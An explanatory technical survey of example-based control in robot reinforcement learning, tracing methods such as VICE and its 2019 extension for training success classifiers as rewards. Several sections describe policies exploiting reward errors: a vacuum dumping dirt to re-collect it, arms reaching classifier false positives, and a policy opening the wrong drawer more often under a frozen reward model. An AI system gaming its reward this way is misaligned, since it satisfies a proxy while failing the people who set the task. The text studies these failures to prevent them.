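# Learning Reward Classifiers from Examples of Successful Outcomes

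## Specifying a task by examples of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and somebody has to decide how to compute it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but a room-tidying robot has no score, and it is hard to write a formula that gives high numbers to tidy rooms and low numbers to untidy ones.

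A user can also define a task through data, by collecting images or sensor readings of the world with the task already done. Each image or reading is a *success example*, which records a single state in which the task is done, without the actions that led to it. A *success classifier* learns to separate these examples from other states, and its output serves as the reward. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) calls the general problem *example-based control*. The agent must find behavior that maximizes the probability of future success, with only success examples to define the task.

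### Four ways to specify one task

In a task from *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a Sawyer robot arm has to insert a book into an empty slot on a bookshelf. The arm starts each attempt at a random position with the book in its gripper. The shelf has more than one empty slot, and any of them will do. The robot's only input is a color image of 84 by 84 pixels.

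A reward formula for this task would need the positions of the book and of every gap on the shelf, which raw pixels don't give directly. The user would have to build a vision system to extract them, or fit the book and the shelf with sensors. Singh and colleagues list earlier robotics projects that used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. Longer tasks also tend to need longer formulas. For example, *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) describes earlier reward functions for driving a nail into a board, with separate terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail has gone in.

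Formulas can also go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt, which can earn more reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In a cloth-draping task, Singh and colleagues tried a reward based only on the gripper's distance from a target point. The gripper moved straight to the point and failed to drape the cloth over the box. This version of the robot also had no camera input, so the formula was not its only handicap, but the formula would have given full reward even if the cloth were crumpled. A rule may be enough when the work always happens in the same place. The robot-training system in *USER* (2026) computes reward from the gripper's pose for such tasks, and offers human judgments and a learned success classifier as alternatives.

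A full demonstration records all the states and actions from the starting position to the shelved book. The user produces it by moving the arm by hand or steering it remotely, and neither is intuitive for most people. More fundamentally, Singh and colleagues object that showing the robot how to do the task defeats a central aim of reinforcement learning, which is for the robot to find that out itself. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that demonstrations can also be biased or not very good.

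One goal image, such as a photograph of the book in the left slot, is far easier to provide. But it specifies a different task, because the robot would carry the book to the left slot from wherever it started, even with the right slot directly in front of it. The obvious reward for a single goal, 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise, also gives the agent nothing to learn from. In a continuous world with some randomness, the chance of an exact match is zero, so every action has a value of zero, as *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) shows. Many methods get around this with a hand-designed measure of distance to the goal, so someone has to write a formula again.

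For the bookshelf task, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success examples, some with the book in one slot and the rest with it in the other. Together, the images defined success as placing the book in either slot, so the robot did not have to match any particular image. The trained robot usually chose the nearer slot.

People can often supply pictures of a completed task even if they could not teach it or do it the robot's way. Someone with two arms can arrange the scene for a one-armed robot. Others may find suitable pictures on the internet. Eysenbach notes that the user can even be bad at the task, provided they can look back over their attempts and pick out the few moments when they succeeded. The examples do not show how to reach the outcome. A picture of a loaded dishwasher, an example from Ablett and colleagues, does not show the long sequence of actions that loaded it, so the agent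 has to discover those actions by exploring.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* s is the situation of the world at one moment, and an *action* a is what the agent does in it. In the bookshelf task, the camera image serves as the state, and an action is a gripper movement. The agent's *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. After an action, the world moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent does not know this probability in advance.

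Rewards count for less the later they arrive. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total, or *return*, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A *sparse reward* arrives only when the task is done, with no credit for progress.

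The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Agents commonly estimate it with a *temporal-difference update*, which corrects the estimate for one state by means of the estimate for the next. In Q-learning, a widely used version, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where α is a step size and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. Murphy's overview works this through for a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the exit, γ = 0.9 and α = 1. When the agent first leaves by the exit, the value of stepping out of the last cell becomes 1. On a later pass the middle cell picks up 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and after that the first cell picks up 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Value spreads backward from the reward, a cell at a time, until the agent has a reason to walk the right way from the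 start.

Each of these updates needs only one transition: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An agent can therefore keep its past transitions in a *replay buffer* and learn from them many times. This is *off-policy* learning, because the policy that collected the data differs from the one being trained. *On-policy* methods need data from the current policy, so they have to collect more whenever it changes. The practical reason to prefer reuse, according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that the agent needs fewer interactions with its environment. This saves time on a physical robot. Ablett and colleagues report that 1,000 steps on their robot arm take roughly four minutes.

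Methods that learn from success examples borrow from two ways of learning from demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an expert's trajectories, and the agent then trains on that reward. *Adversarial imitation* does both steps at once. A classifier learns to separate the expert's behavior from the agent's, while the policy learns to produce behavior that the classifier labels as the expert's. Fu and colleagues write that these methods need the expert to show how to do the task, whereas their own needs the expert to show only what the outcome looks like.

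### Example-based control, formally

The setting is the same as above, but without a reward. Eysenbach and colleagues introduce a success variable e, which equals 1 if the task is done at a given moment and 0 otherwise. The probability that the task counts as done in state s is p(e = 1 | s). It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because some states are ambiguous, such as one where a door is nearly shut.

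Next comes a way of talking about the future without fixing a date. Write s_Δ for the state Δ steps after s. The *discounted future state distribution* of a policy π is

p^π(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^Δ · p^π(s_Δ = s₊ | s, a), summing over Δ = 0, 1, 2, …

In their earlier work on goal-reaching, Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the formula by supposing that the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. The formula then gives the distribution of the state in which the agent stops. With γ = 0.99, the agent stops after 99 steps on average.

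The probability of future success is then the average of p(e = 1 | s₊) over that distribution:

p^π(e₊ = 1 | s, a) = E[ p(e = 1 | s₊) ], with s₊ drawn from p^π(s₊ | s, a)

Example-based control is the problem of finding the policy that makes this probability, averaged over starting states and first actions, as large as possible.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives (1 − γ) · Σ γ^Δ · E[ p(e = 1 | s_Δ) ]. This is the ordinary discounted return with p(e = 1 | s) as the reward, multiplied by the constant 1 − γ, so the best policy is the same in both problems. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a robot that shelves the book at step 15 and leaves it there has a success probability of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. If the book falls out one step later and stays out, the probability is 0.01 × 0.86, or 0.0086. The objective favors early success and, even more strongly, lasting success.

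Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the reward p(e = 1 | s). It has samples from p(s | e = 1), which describes how often each state occurs among successes. Inferring the reward from these samples requires an assumption about how the user obtained them. With a single success state, the problem reduces to reaching one goal.

Ablett and colleagues use a looser formulation. It requires only a reward function R̂ that scores every success example at least as high as any state in the replay buffer, and a policy that maximizes the return under R̂. The reward function can come from a classifier, or it can be 1 for the examples and 0 for everything else. Either way, the examples enter the temporal-difference update directly. The target value for an ordinary state is computed from the state that followed it. A success example has no recorded successor, so Ablett and colleagues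 treat it as leading to itself, as if the task remained complete. RCE, the 2021 method of Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, learns the probability of future success directly, without a separate reward model.

### What an ideal classifier learns

A classifier needs something to compare the success examples with. Call these other states the negatives, and let q(s) be their distribution. Training adjusts the output D(s), a number between 0 and 1, to make log D(s) large on the success examples and log(1 − D(s)) large on the negatives. If the two classes carry equal weight, a state s contributes

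p(s | e = 1) · log D(s) + q(s) · log(1 − D(s))

to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p(s | e = 1) / D(s) = q(s) / (1 − D(s)), and therefore

D(s) = p(s | e = 1) / ( p(s | e = 1) + q(s) )

A classifier flexible enough to set its output separately for every state will reach this value everywhere. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this for a classifier that separates real data from a generator's output, and the same argument applies here. The odds, D(s) / (1 − D(s)), equal p(s | e = 1) / q(s). This *density ratio* measures how much more common the state is among the success examples than among the negatives.

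In the bookshelf task, suppose that 60 percent of the success examples have the book in the left slot and 40 percent have it in the right, and that each slot counts as one state. The negatives could come from a robot that moves at random and puts the book in each slot 2 percent of the time, or from a robot that has learned to use the left slot and puts the book there 60 percent of the time. In both cases, the rest of the negatives are failures.

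| Source of negatives | Book in | Share of success examples | Share of negatives | Output D | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random robot | left slot | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 30 |
| Random robot | right slot | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Robot that uses the left slot | left slot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Robot that uses the left slot | right slot | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 20 |

Both slots are complete successes, so the true reward p(e = 1 | s) is 1 throughout. Yet the output for the left slot drops from 0.97 to 0.50, although neither the task nor the examples have changed. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of a classifier's success probability as the reward. The left slot's reward therefore falls from −0.03, slightly above the right slot's −0.05, to −0.69, well below it. An ideal classifier's output compares two sets of data, and it tracks the probability of success only if the negatives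 are suitable for estimating that probability.

Class weights matter less than the choice of negatives, which can reverse the order of the states, as the table shows. If the negatives carry three times the weight of the success examples, every odds figure in the table falls to a third of its value, and the left slot's 0.97 in the first row becomes 0.91, but the order stays the same. The success classifier in *USER* learned from about 1,600 frames with roughly one success to three failures, and that proportion by itself would only rescale the odds.

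Some states appear in neither set. A book leaning against the front of the shelf may be missing from the success examples because it is a failure, and from the negatives because nobody thought to include it. For such a state, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the classifier does not need to be defined there, which is harmless for their proof. But a neural network will still output some number, possibly a high one, and an agent trained to maximize reward is likely to find it. Singh and colleagues conclude that a *fixed classifier*, whose training ends before policy learning starts, is safe only if its negatives cover the entire state space. VICE, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses *policy-visited negatives*, which are states the agent has reached. A falsely rewarded state is therefore added to the negatives once the agent starts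 visiting it, but so are states in which the agent has correctly placed the book.

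## 2018: classifiers retrained against the policy's own states

### How policies exploit a fixed classifier

Before VICE, researchers usually trained the success classifier first and then the policy. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) used videos of people moving household objects and describing their actions aloud. The researchers trained a detector for spatial relations, such as a can standing on a book, to score the last frames of each demonstration higher than the first. A threshold turned the score into a reward of 0 or 1, which a simulated robot then used to learn to pick up and place objects.

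Fu and colleagues used a simpler version of this recipe as the baseline for VICE. They trained a classifier to separate success examples from an equal number of states that a randomly acting policy had visited. Then they froze the classifier and trained a policy on its output.

A classifier like this can be accurate on test data and still make a bad reward. The test data comes from the same two sources as the training data, so it contains little besides successes and random movements. The policy soon reaches states found in neither source, where the classifier's score can be arbitrary. If a failure gets a high score, reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that led to it, and the policy fails that way more often. Training therefore steers the policy toward the classifier's false positives, even if they are very rare among all possible states.

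*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a robot that has to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moves its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier's success probability rises to 1.0 while the object is still off the marker. The classifier's negative examples had not included an arm position of that kind.

Missed successes do less damage than false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) tested both errors on a simulated arm that had to reach a point in space. Some runs flipped a share of the negative rewards to positive, and others flipped a share of the positive rewards to negative. The arm learned the task even when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false rewards became more common. An agent that misses the reward for some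 successes can still learn from the rest, whereas a false reward reinforces a failure. The rewards were flipped at random, so a given failure was rewarded only some of the time. A fixed classifier makes the same mistake every time the agent returns to a state, which probably makes its errors easier to exploit.

Researchers have tried to make fixed classifiers safer. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gave a reward only when the predicted probability of success passed a threshold. *PAKT* (2026), which still freezes its classifiers before policy learning, uses about 3,000 negatives and 1,500 positives per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module pushed only partway into its slot or touching the wrong slot. Near misses help with mistakes the user can foresee, but nobody would think to photograph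 the peculiar arm position in Singh's example. A threshold does not help there either, because the classifier was fully confident.

Large pretrained reward models have the same weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy against Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera images of an attempt against a written instruction, in this case to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts, and in 14.1 percent it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and these wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the simulator's own record of task completion was the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials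 to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer.

The usual checks would have missed this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, helped by the many failures that made little progress and scored low. But against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 percent, close to chance. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes a behavior more common when it scores above the behaviors it can replace. A wrong-drawer failure could therefore become more common by outscoring attempts in which the robot did almost nothing, even if it scored below a success.

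### Reward as the probability of an event

VICE gives the reward a probabilistic meaning. The success variable e introduced earlier becomes an *event* variable e_t, one for each step t, and the reward is the logarithm of the event's probability:

r(s_t, a_t) = log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the event's probability, so an event that is certain to happen earns 0 and one with a probability of 0.01 earns about −4.6. If the event at each step depends only on the state and action at that step, the total reward along a path is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens at every step, because logarithms turn products into sums.

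A user may want something else. Fu and colleagues distinguish three *queries*, each of which asks the agent to make a different outcome likely:

- ALL: the event happens at every step.
- AT: the event happens at one particular step.
- ANY: the event happens at least once.

Suppose an agent can follow one of two paths, each three steps long. On the first path, the event has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. On the second, it has a probability of 0.4 at every step.

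| Path | Event probabilities | ALL | AT step 3 | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.919 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.784 |

The second path scores seven times as high as the first under ALL, because the event is unlikely at two of the first path's steps and this lowers its product. The first path scores higher under ANY, because it almost certainly produces the event at the end. For a robot that has to shelve a book, ANY or AT is closer to what the user means, since the book cannot be on the shelf while the robot is still carrying it. ALL suits a condition that should hold throughout, such as keeping a cup upright.

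The objective of example-based control is a version of AT in which the step is the random moment when the episode stops.

### From queries to policies

An agent cannot list every path, so it needs a rule that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. For the ALL query, let Q(s_t, a_t) be the logarithm of the probability that the event happens at step t and at every later step. Let V(s_t) be the same quantity before the agent has picked an action, found by averaging exp Q(s_t, a_t) over randomly chosen actions and taking the logarithm. If p_t stands for p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t), the probability of the event at step t, the update, or *backup*, is

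Q(s_t, a_t) = log p_t + log E[ exp V(s_{t+1}) ]

where E averages over the possible next states. The event has to happen now and at all later steps, so the two probabilities multiply and their logarithms add.

For the ANY query, Q(s_t, a_t) is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens at least once from step t onward. It can happen now, or it can fail to happen now and happen later:

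Q(s_t, a_t) = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) · E[ exp V(s_{t+1}) ] )

For the first path in the table, the calculation starts at the last step, where the probability is 0.9. One step earlier, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. At the first step, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.919, which matches the table. The ALL backup gives 0.9, then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, then 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009.

With either query, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Better actions are more likely, and an action has zero probability only if it cannot produce the event. This connects VICE to *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, in which the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

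The ANY backup can overstate the chance of success when the event probability reflects uncertainty about what counts as success. A door that is nearly shut might have an event probability of 0.4. If the robot leaves it there for ten steps, the ANY probability rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994, because the formula treats each step as an independent chance of success. But waiting does not shut the door, and a user who would reject the state at the first step would also reject it at the tenth.

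The agent can compute these backups exactly only in small problems. For continuous states and actions, Fu and colleagues train a policy whose trajectories match those described by the query as closely as possible, an approximation that explains the word "variational" in the method's name. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) applied variational methods to reaching a desired outcome without a hand-specified reward or knowledge of the system's dynamics.

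### Which examples each query needs

So far, we have assumed that the event probabilities are known. In practice, VICE has to learn them from examples, and the query determines what kind of examples it can use.

Under the ALL query, the probability of a whole trajectory τ, given that the event happened at every step, is

p(τ | all events = 1) ∝ p(s₀) · Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp( Σ log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) )

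if random actions are all equally likely. The first two factors describe where the trajectory starts and how the world responds. The last one makes trajectories with a higher total log-probability more likely.

*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard way to infer a reward from demonstrations, uses the same formula with r(s_t, a_t) in place of log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t). It assumes that an expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is thus the ALL case of VICE, where the event means roughly "the expert is acting well at this step". Because the event is assumed to happen at every step, the user has to provide full demonstrations that cover every step.

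An AT query refers to a single step. The examples that bear on it are states and actions from a moment when the event happened, with a probability proportional to

p(s_t, a_t) · p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t)

This expression does not include the steps before and after, so the user does not have to record them. An ANY query also needs only one occurrence of the event, and the user can again give an example of it without the surrounding steps.

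The policy can be trained with a different query from the one used to explain the examples. Fu and colleagues learned event probabilities from success states, then trained policies with both the ALL and ANY queries. ALL then no longer requires demonstrations, and it rewards the agent for getting to states that resemble success early and staying in them.

### The training loop

VICE starts with the user's success examples, an untrained policy and an untrained classifier. It then repeats four steps:

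1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The classifier trains to separate the user's examples from these new records.
3. The program computes a reward from the classifier.
4. The policy trains on that reward, with the backup or objective that fits the chosen query.

The user provides no negatives, because the states the policy visits serve as negatives. In the green object example, the peculiar arm position would enter the next batch as a negative, and the classifier would learn to score it low. One round of negatives would not be enough, because each policy update can lead to states that no earlier batch contained.

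*SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, compares the process to a generative adversarial network, with the policy as the generator and the classifier as the *discriminator*. Training ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's states from the user's examples.

That ending creates a problem for a plain classifier. Once the two sets of data match, its best output is 0.5 everywhere, and a reward computed from that output is the same in every state. A policy trained from scratch on such a reward would learn nothing. VICE avoids this with a discriminator that already contains the policy's own action probabilities:

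D(s, a) = p(s, a) / ( p(s, a) + π(a | s) )

Training adjusts p(s, a), while π(a | s) can be computed directly because the policy is known. The idea comes from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to whole trajectories. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) turned it into a practical method for single steps, called AIRL, which VICE adapts to success examples.

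The reward in step 3 is log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D equals π / (p + π), the denominators cancel:

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = log p(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The first term represents the log-probability of the event. The second is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes, so it supplies the bonus for varied behavior. If p is 0.6 for an action that the policy takes with probability 0.2, then D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If the policy later takes the action with probability 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0, even though log p, the learned estimate for the event, is still −0.51.

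This explains a discrepancy that a reviewer of the VICE paper pointed out in the reviews published by the conference, NeurIPS (2018). The reviewer noted that the theorems use the log-probability of the event as the reward, whereas the algorithm uses a difference between two logarithms. With the discriminator above, that difference is the log-probability plus the bonus that maximum-entropy learning adds anyway. The objection would hold for an ordinary classifier, and the reviewer found it unclear which of the two the paper used.

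VICE only partly corrects for the policy. When the classifier scores whole trajectories, as in the version by Finn and colleagues, the best p does not depend on the policy. When it scores single steps, an ideal classifier's odds also depend on how often the policy visits the state, and dividing by π(a | s) accounts only for which action the policy chooses there. So p can fall for the left slot as the robot places more books in it, much as the plain classifier's output did in the earlier bookshelf example. Singh and colleagues accordingly describe p as recovering the event probability at convergence. Until then, VICE's negatives include real successes, a problem that later work on unlabeled data tried to fix. Eysenbach and colleagues object more broadly that a policy that maximizes VICE's probability ratio does not in general maximize the probability of future success.

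The classifier can also lose earlier corrections. Once the policy stops visiting a state that the classifier wrongly scored as a success, that state disappears from new batches of negatives, and later training may raise its score again. In AIRL, Fu and colleagues reduced this effect by drawing negatives from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

Early in policy training, the policy's states look nothing like the success examples, and a classifier trained to convergence can give all of these states success probabilities close to zero. *MURAL* (2021) found that the policy then gets little or no indication of which states are closer to success.

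### ALL and ANY on two simulated tasks

Fu and colleagues first compared the queries using event probabilities they specified themselves, so that errors in a learned classifier could not affect the result. They used two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner has to reach a target position, whereas the standard version rewards speed. In Lobber, a robot arm has to throw a block to a target. They ran five trials and recorded the average and smallest distances to the target.

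Policies trained with ALL generally earned higher returns, while policies trained with ANY reached the target more accurately, as expected from their definitions. ALL penalizes every step spent far from the target, so it favors a policy that does reasonably well throughout. Under ANY, a policy can score well with one very good step even if many others are poor. Comparing returns also favors ALL, because the return is the sum of log-probabilities, which ALL maximizes. For a user who wants a block to land on a target, the smallest distance is probably the better measure.

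### VICE against a fixed classifier

The main experiment tested learned event probabilities on three simulated tasks, with the fixed classifier described earlier as the baseline.

In Maze, the agent has to move a point through a small maze to a goal, using an overhead image. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to crawl to a spot 3 meters from its start, using its coordinates and joint angles. In Pusher, a seven-joint arm has to push a cylinder to a goal, using camera images and its joint positions and speeds. Fu and colleagues provided 1,000 success states for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher.

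Averaged over five trials, VICE ended closer to the goal than the fixed classifier on all three tasks. With the ALL query, the ant finished 0.64 from its goal under VICE and 2.71 under the fixed classifier. For the cylinder in Pusher, the distances were 0.09 and 0.25. The advantage in Maze was smaller.

The Ant result is the most striking because the fixed classifier left the robot almost as far from the goal as it was at the start. A likely reason is that a randomly moving ant stays near its starting point. A classifier trained on those states would learn to score the start low and the goal high, but would learn little about the ground in other directions. The ant could then collect reward by crawling in one of those directions. Random movement covers more of a small maze, which would explain why the fixed classifier did better there. Final distances alone can't confirm this explanation,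 since an ant that received no useful signal could also end up far from the goal.

Later experiments by Singh and colleagues show more clearly that fixed classifiers fail, but not always why. On a real robot arm, a fixed classifier produced no successes in ten trials on each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and shelving a book. In simulation, it failed in four of five runs on a door-opening task. The true sparse reward failed just as often, although it has no false positives to exploit. Retraining may therefore help partly by providing a reward that rises gradually as the agent approaches success, as well as by removing false positives.

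### The price of the 2018 method

VICE removed the need to supply negatives but required many positives. The 10,000 success states used for Pusher would be hard for a person to collect with a camera and a real cylinder. Singh and colleagues later put the usual requirement for image tasks at around 50,000. The set of positives stays fixed during training while the supply of negatives grows. With few positives, a neural network can memorize the individual images, and the policy may then get no credit for a success that looks slightly different.

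The method also needed a lot of experience. Fu and colleagues trained the policy on-policy and drew the classifier's negatives from the same fresh data. Singh and colleagues estimate that this requires millions of steps. Ablett and colleagues' robot arm would have to move continuously for 67 hours to complete one million. *REBOOT* (2023), which used VICE to train a real robot hand, had to adapt the method to start from data stored during earlier tasks.

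The original VICE did not require users to record how to reach success, but each success example needed an action as well as a state because the discriminator's formula contains π(a | s). A photograph of a shelved book does not include an action, and a user who arranged the scene by hand never performed one that the robot could copy. In 2019, Singh and colleagues removed the need for recorded actions by sampling the missing action from the current policy, and they also made the method work with stored data.

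## 2019: from simulation to real robots with a few user labels

For the Pusher task, Fu and colleagues trained VICE for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or ten million steps. The real Sawyer arm that Singh and colleagues used a year later took about four hours to run 25,000 steps. At that speed, the Pusher run would have taken the arm about 1,600 hours, or more than two months nonstop.

Singh and colleagues changed the method so that the same arm learned the bookshelf task in about three hours. The user supplied 80 images without actions and then answered 75 yes-or-no questions during training, whereas Pusher had required 10,000 success examples with actions.

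### Reusing old experience

Singh and colleagues replaced VICE's on-policy learner with *soft actor-critic*, an off-policy method. It trains two neural networks on random batches from a replay buffer: a critic, which estimates the Q-function, and an actor, which is the policy. The policy maximizes

J(π) = Σ E[ r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ]

The second term is the bonus for varied behavior from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. VICE's ALL query leads to the same objective, with the log-probability of the event as the reward. If f(s) is the classifier's estimate of that log-probability, the reward is just f(s), because soft actor-critic adds the −log π term itself. Using soft actor-critic also commits the method to the ALL query.

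The buffer stores states and actions but no rewards. The program computes rewards with the latest classifier each time it draws a batch, so once the classifier stops scoring a state as a success, all stored visits to that state lose their reward.

The classifier's negatives also come from the buffer, which is harder to justify. VICE calls for negatives from the current policy, while the buffer holds the behavior of every policy since training began. In principle, an *importance weight* corrects the mismatch by multiplying each negative's contribution by

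p_π(s, a) / p_R(s, a)

where p_π is how often the current policy produces that state and action, and p_R is how often they occur in the buffer. In practice, both quantities are hard to estimate. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had met the same problem in adversarial imitation and warned that the weights could make the classifier's updates very noisy. They left the weights out and found that the method still worked well. Their off-policy approach cut the number of interactions with the environment by a factor of ten on average.

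Singh and colleagues cite this result and the 2016 analysis by Finn and colleagues as theoretical support, but the theory only partly supports their method. Finn and colleagues allow for old samples by replacing the current policy's probabilities in the discriminator with a combination of all the past policies' probabilities. Singh and colleagues kept the current policy's π(a | s). Suppose exp f(s) is 0.6 and the buffer contains an old action that the current policy takes with probability 0.02. The discriminator outputs 0.6 / 0.62, or about 0.97. Since the program labels this sample a negative, training pushes f(s) down sharply, even though the output is high mostly because the policy changed.

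Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, later objected that unweighted negatives remove the guarantee that the policy will match the expert. Their method gives older data progressively less weight, and it outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on simulated control tasks, with and without images. The method also combines many policies and uses a different classifier loss, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

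With success examples, old negatives may even help. In the earlier bookshelf example, a plain classifier's output for the left slot fell to 0.5 once the robot put the book there 60 percent of the time, the same share as in the success examples. If the buffer holds many early failures, the left slot might make up only 10 percent of the negatives. The odds would then be 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, giving an output of 0.86. The buffer also keeps past mistakes among the negatives, as the stored rounds in AIRL do.

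The disadvantage is that the classifier responds more slowly to new mistakes. If the policy finds a false positive after 15,000 steps and stays there for the next 250, those states make up only 1.6 percent of the buffer, whereas they could be most of the negatives in an on-policy batch.

### Success examples without actions

The VICE discriminator needs an action for each success image, so Singh and colleagues sample one from the current policy given that image. They argue that the policy approaches the expert's as training converges, which gives the sampled actions the same distribution as an expert's. Before convergence, the match is only approximate.

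The argument also assumes that there is an expert action to approach, which is doubtful when someone arranged the scene by hand. A more practical justification is that the user cares about the state. In the algorithm, f depends only on the state, and the sampled action is used only to compute the π(a | s) term.

### Smoothing the classifier's output

Neural networks can change their output abruptly after a small change in the input. A success classifier that jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at the edge of success gives the robot little more guidance than a sparse reward. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output with a technique that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, had developed for image recognition and other classification tasks. It blends pairs of training samples and blends their labels in the same proportion:

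s̃ = λ · s_i + (1 − λ) · s_j

ỹ = λ · y_i + (1 − λ) · y_j

If λ is 0.7, each pixel in the combined image is a blend of 70 percent success image and 30 percent failure image, and the label is 0.7. The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Singh and colleagues set α to 1, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Higher values of α tend to produce more even blends.

Training on these blends encourages the classifier's output to change gradually between the two classes. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that networks trained this way respond less sharply to small changes in images that lie between training samples. But blending a photograph of a book in the gripper with one of the book on the shelf produces two faint books, not a book halfway to the shelf, so the technique doesn't guarantee that the reward will rise as the robot makes progress. In simulation, the technique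 greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance on pushing a mug.

Mixup may also limit the damage from successes that end up among the negatives. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with random ones. The test error at the end of training was 16.6 percent with ordinary training and 6.4 percent with mixup. However, that experiment used a much stronger setting, with α at 8, and its wrong labels were random, whereas VICE's wrong labels are concentrated on the states that the robot should reach.

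Later robot systems kept using the technique. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) combined it with other ways of restraining the classifier, on the grounds that recognizing goal states is easier than learning to reach them, especially early in training.

### Asking about the highest-scoring state

These changes made VICE faster, but it still relied on the examples of success that the user supplied at the start. Singh and colleagues added *active queries*, in which the program shows the user an image from the robot's recent experience and the user labels whether it shows a success.

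A common approach in active learning is to ask the user to label the state the classifier is least sure of, such as one with a score of 0.5. Singh and colleagues tried this and got poor results. Their program instead picks the highest-scoring state among all those visited since the last query. The policy seeks out high-scoring states, so that is where a false positive does harm. Labeling a state that scores 0.5 would improve the classifier's accuracy but might not affect the robot's behavior. If the high-scoring state is a real success, the user has also supplied another positive example, which is much rarer than a negative one.

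The queries can be used with or without VICE. Reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ) starts with an ordinary classifier trained on labeled states and updates it only with the user's answers. VICE-RAQ trains its classifier on both the user's answers and negatives from the replay buffer, so the same answer has a different effect than in RAQ.

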